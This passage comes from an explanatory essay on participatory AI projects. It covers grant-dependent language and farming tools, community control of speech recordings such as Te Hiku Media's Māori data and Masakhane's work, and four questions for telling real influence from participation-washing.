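Short grants particularly limit participation because people usually have the most to say about a system once they can try it. Tabale's testers found its language problem only by using a prototype. If a three-month project takes two months to produce a prototype, the team has one month left to respond to feedback, which is probably enough to change a menu but not the system's purpose.

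Dependence on grants also affects who leads. One interviewee's organisation hesitated to volunteer to lead a joint application because its university partner had won more grants. The university could therefore end up in charge without anyone deciding that it understood the problem better.

The two systems in use were a chatbot for farmers and a tool for detecting misinformation during elections. The organisation behind each had started the project, helped to lead it and obtained training for its staff. With that training, the organisation behind the chatbot could keep it running after its university partner left. The misinformation tool used a simple statistical method that did not need highly trained analysts.

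Two successes are too few to show which of these things mattered. Starting the project was not enough, because five other interviewees had also started projects for their organisations, and none of those reached users. Lin and colleagues contacted 50 organisations they had found through English-language websites and reports, and 14 replied. Projects that failed without publicity may therefore be missing, so the true success rate could be lower than two in 14.

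Donors could reduce these problems without giving up control of their money. They could pay for a few months of discussion before anyone sets the goal, and set aside part of the grant for running costs. However, they would have to approve a budget before knowing what it would buy.

### Who controls the recordings

Recordings of a language can remain useful long after a service closes, and people can use them for purposes the speakers never discussed. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) compares two communities that handled this differently.

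Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers working with its language project recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community then refused to let companies have the recordings. Its argument, as Birhane and colleagues present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds the tools for a language influences its future.
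2. Companies with no connection to the language would build tools for their own purposes.
3. Sharing the recordings would let them do so.
4. So Māori should keep control of the recordings, build the tools themselves and be the main people to benefit.

Masakhane is a network working on African languages. It required no particular qualification, and more than 400 people from over 20 countries joined. They voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between tasks, from supplying sentences to building models. Together they produced standard tests for translation from English into 39 African languages.

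Masakhane's members had a lot of control over the research but less over what happened to the results. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could use the data and tools to improve their own products and give little back. Companies have the computing power to profit from such data, which many speakers of the languages lack. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so they were well placed to know how useful such data is to a company.

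Keeping data closed also has drawbacks. If companies cannot get recordings of a language, the phones and apps they make, which many speakers may want, will probably recognize it less well. Some of the best uses of data are hard to predict. The developers who reused the University of Ghana's Akan recordings for impaired speech might have given up if they had needed to negotiate permission.

Open data can also remain available after the project that paid for it ends. VOICES released recordings and pronunciation dictionaries in Bambara and Bomu under Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. It had used the Bambara recordings to build a small speech recogniser for Tabale, which correctly recognised more than 90 percent of replies about whether people would attend a meeting. Anyone building a similar system can still use this material, even though Tabale is no longer running.

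Someone also has to control access to closed data, and whoever does so decides for every speaker. Some Māori may want the recordings to be open, just as some members of a farmers' organisation may disagree with its leaders.

The balance depends partly on what the data contains, since a report of who attacked whom poses much more risk than a recording of somebody saying "seven". *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI* describes the dilemma at Ushahidi, whose software has let people report violence, disasters and other problems since 2008. AI systems often misunderstand African languages and societies because they have too little data from them, and Ushahidi's reports could help. Lungati writes that the organisation's instinct is still to share the reports openly. But releasing them without safeguards could endanger the people they describe and let other organisations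 profit without giving anything in return.

Ushahidi has not settled on a solution. Lungati is looking at rules for communities to agree on before they share data, new kinds of licence, ways to share benefits, and duties for organisations after they train an AI system on the data. A licence could, for instance, let speakers' groups and local universities use recordings for free, while a foreign company would have to pay or provide a free version of whatever it built.

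Such a licence would be difficult to enforce. Outsiders can rarely tell which recordings a company used to train a model, and removing their influence afterwards is hard. A village association is also unlikely to sue a company on another continent. The licence would work best with companies that worry about their reputation or need more recordings later. It would be safer not to release sensitive reports at all.

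### Telling influence from participation-washing

Companies and aid projects can benefit from looking participatory. Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation uses that appearance to legitimise decisions that participants could not change. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) summarises an influential account by Mona Sloane and colleagues, who argue that some projects mainly use participants' labour to improve an existing system, and that others consult people too briefly to give them any power. In their view, participation makes a project more just only if it involves long-term relationships and gives the community power over decisions.

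Birhane and colleagues show that the problem is much older than AI. In the 1920s, British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make colonial rule look legitimate. They also quote "I participate, you participate, he participates, we participate, you participate … they profit" from a 1968 French poster.

Four practical questions help to tell real influence from its appearance:

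- Could participants change the goal, or only the way others pursued it?
- Could they stop the project without losing other help they depended on?
- Could they see the budget, including what the organisers were paid?
- Could they keep the system afterwards, with the data, equipment and skills to run it?

Birhane and colleagues list 17 questions for people who organise participation, including some about changing the goal, refusing to take part and owning the results. None is about the budget, but the interviews by Lin and colleagues suggest that one should be, because whoever controlled the money often controlled the goal too. The table applies the four questions to RadioMarché and to Te Hiku's recordings.

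| Question | RadioMarché | Te Hiku's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Could participants change the goal? | Partly. Sahel Eco had chosen it before the researchers built anything | Yes. The Māori community decided what the recordings were for |
| Could they stop the project? | Farmers could stop sending offers, and stations could stop broadcasting | Yes. The community could refuse any use of the recordings, and it turned companies away |
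| Could they see the budget? | De Boer and colleagues do not mention it | Birhane and colleagues do not mention it |
| Could they keep the system? | Only the laptop version, and only if somebody paid the running costs | Yes. The community kept the recordings and planned to build its own tools |

RadioMarché does much worse than Te Hiku, but that does not make it participation-washing, which depends on what the organisers claim as well as how much power they share. The brochure describes "close collaboration with local farmers", which seems somewhat generous. When de Boer and colleagues described the first version, the Sahel Eco employee was the only person using the web form, and radio producers had judged the sound quality. It would have been misleading to say the farmers had designed it, but not to say it was built around a system they already used.

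Te Hiku also had an easier task, because it was a Māori organisation working on its own language with its own speakers. A university that works with farmers on another continent cannot copy that arrangement, but it can publish the budget and agree in advance who will keep the equipment and data.

### Is a little consultation better than none?

People who run modest consultations can reply that these tests are too strict. Five farmers near Tominian improved Tabale with their comments, although they had no control over its purpose or platform. Data & Society likewise argues that people who know the setting where a system will operate can help identify harms its developers would miss. If every project had to offer full control, many organisations would probably stop consulting communities.

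Many of Lin and colleagues' interviewees also valued projects that had fallen short, because they had learned something, understood their own problem better or gained publicity that might help them win funding. This is some evidence that limited participation is worthwhile, but people who depend on future grants have good reason to speak well of past projects.

A consultation can also do harm. Data & Society cites a warning by Alex Ahmed that symbolic participation can weaken protest, because people who feel they have been heard may stop organising. Corsi, Melis and colleagues warn in *From inclusion to illusion* that participation can smooth over conflict in ways that benefit those already in power. It can also raise false hopes. The interviewee behind the farmers' chatbot told Lin and colleagues that a system that leads people in a disaster to expect help can do more harm than good if no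 help comes.

The value of a short consultation therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Two hours with ten farmers is a gain if the company would otherwise have asked nobody, but the farmers are worse off if their organisation was about to demand a veto and the company offers those two hours instead. Some decisions also need more authority than any workshop can give. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by a company cannot replace elections and laws, especially where a system helps the state enforce its rules.

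Organisers can avoid most of the dishonesty by saying at the start which decisions are still open. They might tell farmers, "We have already decided to build a weather service, and you can choose the language and the time of the call." The offer is limited, but farmers can judge whether it is worth an afternoon. Afterwards, the organisers should explain which of the farmers' suggestions they adopted, which they rejected and why.
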